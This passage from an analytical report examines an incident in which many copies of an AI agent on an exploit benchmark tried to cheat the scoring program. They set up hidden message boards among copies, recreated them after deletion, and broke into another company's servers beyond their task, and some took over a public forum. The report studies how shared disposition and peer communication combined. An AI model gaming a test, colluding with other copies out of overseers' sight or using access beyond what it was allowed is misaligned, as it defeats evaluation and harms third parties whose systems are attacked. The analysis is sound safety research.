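Most of the 1,200 agents were already looking for a way to cheat before they read any messages. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30–40% of its programs can't be broken into in the way the test requires. Agents with such tasks were searching for ways to cheat, and that search is usually what led them to the board. The 1,200 were a small minority of the agents that OpenAI had started, so the 90% figure describes a self-selected group rather than a random sample of copies.

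Copies also came up with the same way to communicate more than once. Agents had used the shared store for messages in June, and OpenAI says that it erased everything on July 6. Two days later, one group of agents had set up a new board. About five hours after that, another agent that didn't know about the first board set up the one that grew. Clark (2026) reports another case in the AI research newsletter *Import AI 472*, in which agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's took over a German message board and wrote 18,000 posts during a task that involved searching the web.

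Even an agent involved had trouble telling spread from disposition. When replies began to arrive, the agent that had started the main board apparently concluded that many agents had discovered messaging at the same time, but most of the replies were answers to its own first message.

#### How the two combined

Most likely, a common disposition made the agents ready to join, and the messages determined when they did so and what they attacked. Most already wanted to deceive the program that scored the test, and the post about Hugging Face gave them a method. They hoped that Hugging Face's files would reveal how that program worked. According to Wijk and colleagues, agents recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but expected it to help the group's research on cheating and were generally inclined to help their peers.

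This is closer to a shared failure that stays hidden until one copy finds an opportunity and tells the others. It differs from the spread that Papadopoulos and colleagues measured, in which an agent took on an aim it hadn't had before. For a tree, a shared failure combined with communication between copies is worse than either alone. If each copy that hears of the opportunity takes it 90% of the time, then a majority of three independent copies will choose to take it about 97% of the time, so voting makes the outcome more likely.

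A mistaken belief lasted in the same way. The agents worked out within hours how to produce the secret codes that counted as proof of success. But they had read a paper about the test and concluded that the scoring program would also check how they had obtained the codes. As far as the investigators know, OpenAI's version didn't check this, and the agents could have got full marks by handing the codes in. Instead, hundreds of them spent days trying to defeat the check they expected. Because they had all drawn the same reasonable conclusion from the same paper, their agreement was not additional evidence that it was correct.

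Researchers could separate the two causes by giving isolated copies the same impossible tasks and the same working method of attack, presented as something they had come across rather than as a message from a peer. Disposition would explain nearly everything if about 90% of the copies used the method, whereas encouragement from other agents would explain most of the difference if only 20% did. Wijk and colleagues couldn't run this test because OpenAI had withdrawn the main model from use, even by its own researchers.

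Their account has other limits. They had six days on OpenAI's premises and about 1,300 very long transcripts, so GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had itself taken part, did much of the reading. They found that it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report, though the investigators say it removed nothing else important to their conclusions.

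#### How far the agents were from human copies

These agents were trying to get a high score, and they had tools, internet access and, in some cases, several days to work. None of them imitated a particular person, and they weren't answering one another's questions in a tree. Their training may explain much of their behaviour. One researcher told the investigators that the agents had learned to collaborate with other agents in certain cases, and OpenAI has said that agents were already using unauthorised message boards during training in May. OpenAI withheld some details of how it trained the main model, so nobody outside the company can say how much of the tendency to help other agents came from rewards and how much from human writing.

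A carefully chosen overseer would probably refuse to break into another company's servers to pass a test, and so would a faithful copy. But copies of that overseer would be as uniform as these agents were. If the overseer had a weakness that only a rare opportunity brings out, testing a single copy might never reveal it, and the first copy to find the opportunity could tell all the others.
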